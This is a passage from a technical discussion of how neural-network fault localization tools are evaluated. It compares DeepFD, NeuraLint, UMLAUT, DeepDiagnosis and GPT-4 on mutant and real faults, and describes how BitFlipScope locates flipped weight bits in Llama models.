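Mutants are easier to obtain than real faults because they don't have to be reconstructed from forum posts. DeepCrime makes 24 kinds of change to a Keras program or its training data, each based on the study of 793 real faults, and then trains the result.

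The mutants cover only some of the faults that occur in practice. Jahangirova and colleagues judged that DeepCrime could recreate 62 of the 305 benchmark faults, even if applied several times to the same program. Without SFData and TFBugs2018, which contain array shapes and TensorFlow code that DeepCrime doesn't handle, the figure is 61 of 142, or 43%. DeepCrime also makes one change at a time, while 38% of the real faults combine several mistakes.

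### Four tools on the same 22 faults

Humbatova and colleagues ran DeepFD, NeuraLint, UMLAUT and DeepDiagnosis on 13 DeepCrime mutants and nine real faults. The mutants were classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and news articles. The real faults came from DeepFD's benchmark of 58, only nine of which the group could reproduce.

The table shows average recall, first against the known fix alone and then against any other fix that worked as well. The last row shows GPT-4, which Kim and colleagues tested on the same faults in 2025.

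| Tool | Real faults: known fix | Real faults: any equal fix | Mutants: known fix | Mutants: any equal fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| NeuraLint | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| UMLAUT | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Measured against the known fix, the four tools had a precision between 0.18 and 0.23, and GPT-4 reached 0.39. NeuraLint's recall over all 22 faults was 0.22, compared with 0.705 in its developers' evaluation. That evaluation used a different set of programs, and NeuraLint could not process three of the 22 programs.

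DeepFD leads clearly only on the real faults, which come from its own benchmark. Its developers chose the five types of mistake it diagnoses partly because they were common in that benchmark. DeepFD also doesn't report which layer has the wrong activation function. It got credit for two such faults anyway, and without that credit its overall recall falls from 0.31 to 0.21, about the same as NeuraLint and UMLAUT.

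UMLAUT advised using a softmax in the last layer for 20 of the 22 programs, and DeepDiagnosis did so for 15, although most of those programs already had one. The researchers removed this misleading advice before scoring, so users would see lower precision than reported.

A simple baseline could ignore the program and always report all five of DeepFD's types of mistake. Against the known fixes, its recall over the 22 faults would be 0.74 and its precision 0.25, both higher than any of the four tools achieved. On the nine real faults, it would also beat GPT-4 on recall, 0.81 to 0.62, with the same precision of 0.42. Neither study includes such a baseline. The scores therefore don't show that any of the four tools gives a programmer more information about these programs than a list of common mistakes would.

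The nine real faults also have the defects that Jahangirova and colleagues describe. One is the "MNIST" program trained on rows of ones and zeros. Another is the program with the rescaling typo, for which the answer key lists the preprocessing, the activation functions and the batch size. A tool that reported only the preprocessing would find everything wrong with the programmer's network but have a recall of 0.33.

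### Counting other fixes that work as well

Humbatova and colleagues looked for other fixes with a search they call neutrality analysis. The name comes from work on ordinary programs, where a mutation is neutral if it leaves the program's test results unchanged. Their version starts from the faulty program and works as follows:

1. Make every copy that differs in one setting. The changes include another loss function or optimizer, ten times or a tenth of the learning rate, twice or half the epochs, and a duplicated or deleted layer.
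2. Train each copy ten times and average its accuracy (or its loss, if it predicts a number).
3. Keep each copy that does at least as well as the program it came from.
4. Add each copy that does at least as well as the known fix to the list of alternative fixes.
5. Repeat from the best five copies, and stop after 48 hours.

The search found an average of 69 alternatives per mutant and 28 per real fault. It found 291 for one MNIST mutant and none within the time limit for four of the 22 faults. A copy passes step 4 if its average is at least as high as the known fix's, so when a search tries hundreds of copies, some probably pass by luck.

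In one CIFAR-10 mutant, DeepCrime had given one layer bad starting weights. DeepFD instead reported faults in the optimizer, activation function, loss function and number of epochs, so its recall was 0. The search found ten other repairs, and DeepFD's list completely covered at least one of them. Counting these repairs as correct raised its recall to 1, with a precision of 0.25.

Part of the increase comes from the scoring method. The researchers score each tool against whichever fix best matches its answer, so recall can only stay the same or rise, and long lists have more chances to match. A random list of the same length would also gain, and comparing the two gains would show how much of the improvement is beyond chance.

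Accepting alternative fixes also changes what the evaluation measures. In the CIFAR-10 mutant, the mistake was certainly the starting weights, because DeepCrime changed only those. A different optimizer or longer training may make up for bad starting weights, but neither the original optimizer nor the training length caused the problem. For a mutant, then, the known change is the right answer to what went wrong, while the longer list shows what a programmer could change to get a working network. The longer list is easier to justify for real faults, because the accepted answer on a forum is only one person's suggestion and may be a partial fix.

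### Language models as localizers

Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 the code, the task and usually the name of the dataset, and it returned 6.5 answers on average. Only 58% of the answers named a type of fault, and the rest were assumptions or general advice. In one of ten repeats on the same program, GPT-4 got stuck in a loop and produced 191 answers before reaching its length limit.

GPT-4 identified the planted mistake in every repeat on all 13 mutants. This was clearly better than the constant list of five common mistake types, which would have found nine. Its results varied much more on the real faults. In a regression program with one known mistake, a wrong learning rate, it found the mistake in only one of ten repeats.

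Kim and colleagues argue that the mutants partly answer the concern that GPT-4 had seen the solutions in training, since DeepCrime's altered programs were not in the training data. But the original programs may have been, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers are among the most common teaching examples. A model that has memorized the usual version can spot the one line that differs. That is useful for debugging common programs, but the test doesn't show how well GPT-4 would do on unusual ones.

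The study's repair results suggest that recall of good settings matters a lot. Kim and colleagues asked three GPT models to choose better settings without telling them which ones were faulty, after finding that a prompt identifying the faulty settings made little difference. The seven mutants of the news classifier had different faults and accuracies from 28% to 67%, but all of them reached 81% with each model, close to the original program's 82%. The models probably proposed much the same good configuration each time, which repairs the network without locating the fault.

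GPT-4 was the only model the study tested as a localizer. Newer models would probably score higher, but their training data may include the published benchmark and its answers.

### When the wrong weight is known

After training, decaying memory chips, cosmic radiation or a deliberate attack can flip a bit in one of a network's stored weights. For example, an 8-bit weight of 5 is stored as 00000101. Flipping the first bit gives 10000101, which stands for −123 in the usual encoding. The change is a fault by any definition, because training did not produce the new value.

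In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) tested a localizer on two language models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, by flipping bits in four blocks of each. One flip lowered the smaller model's accuracy on MMLU from 61% to 3.2%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

If an undamaged copy of the model exists, BitFlipScope runs both copies on the same inputs and finds the first block where their internal states diverge. It then narrows the search to the attention or feed-forward part of that block, compares short fingerprints of the weight matrices, and checks individual entries only where the fingerprints differ. The search identified the damaged part in every case, and putting the old weights back restored the original accuracy. Comparing every weight would also find the flip, but the staged search is faster, with about 17 million comparisons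 instead of 1.9 billion in the researchers' example.

Without a clean copy, BitFlipScope can identify only the block. It multiplies a block's contribution by a factor α between 0.6 and 1.4, measures the loss on test questions, and adds up the changes:

score = Σ over α of |loss with the block scaled by α − normal loss|.

A damaged block has an unusually high score, because strengthening it makes the errors worse and weakening it reduces them. The damaged block ranked first in all eight tests, which would be extremely unlikely by chance. Switching it off raised the smaller model's accuracy from 3.2% to 51% and the larger model's from 3.9% to 56%, compared with 69% before the flip.

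Karamat and colleagues chose which bits to flip with an attack method that selects large weights with large gradients, so that each flip would do a lot of damage. The score should find these flips most easily because it measures how strongly the loss reacts to a block. Arachne had a similar advantage in its test with an altered weight. A fairer test would also include random flips and measure how the detection rate falls as the damage gets smaller.

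Injected faults are still the best way to catch a localizer that doesn't work, because the researcher knows where the fault is and can tell when the method misses it. The undamaged network serves as a control for false alarms. Restoring the old value and changing nothing else gives the cleanest removal test.

Success on injected faults is much weaker evidence about ordinary errors, which come from weights that training adjusted together and have no earlier correct value to restore. Karamat and colleagues also ran the version without a reference on the undamaged 3-billion-weight model, using half the detection threshold of the main tests. It flagged no block, which was correct because nobody had flipped a bit. The same model gets 39% of MMLU questions wrong, and nobody knows a true location for those errors.
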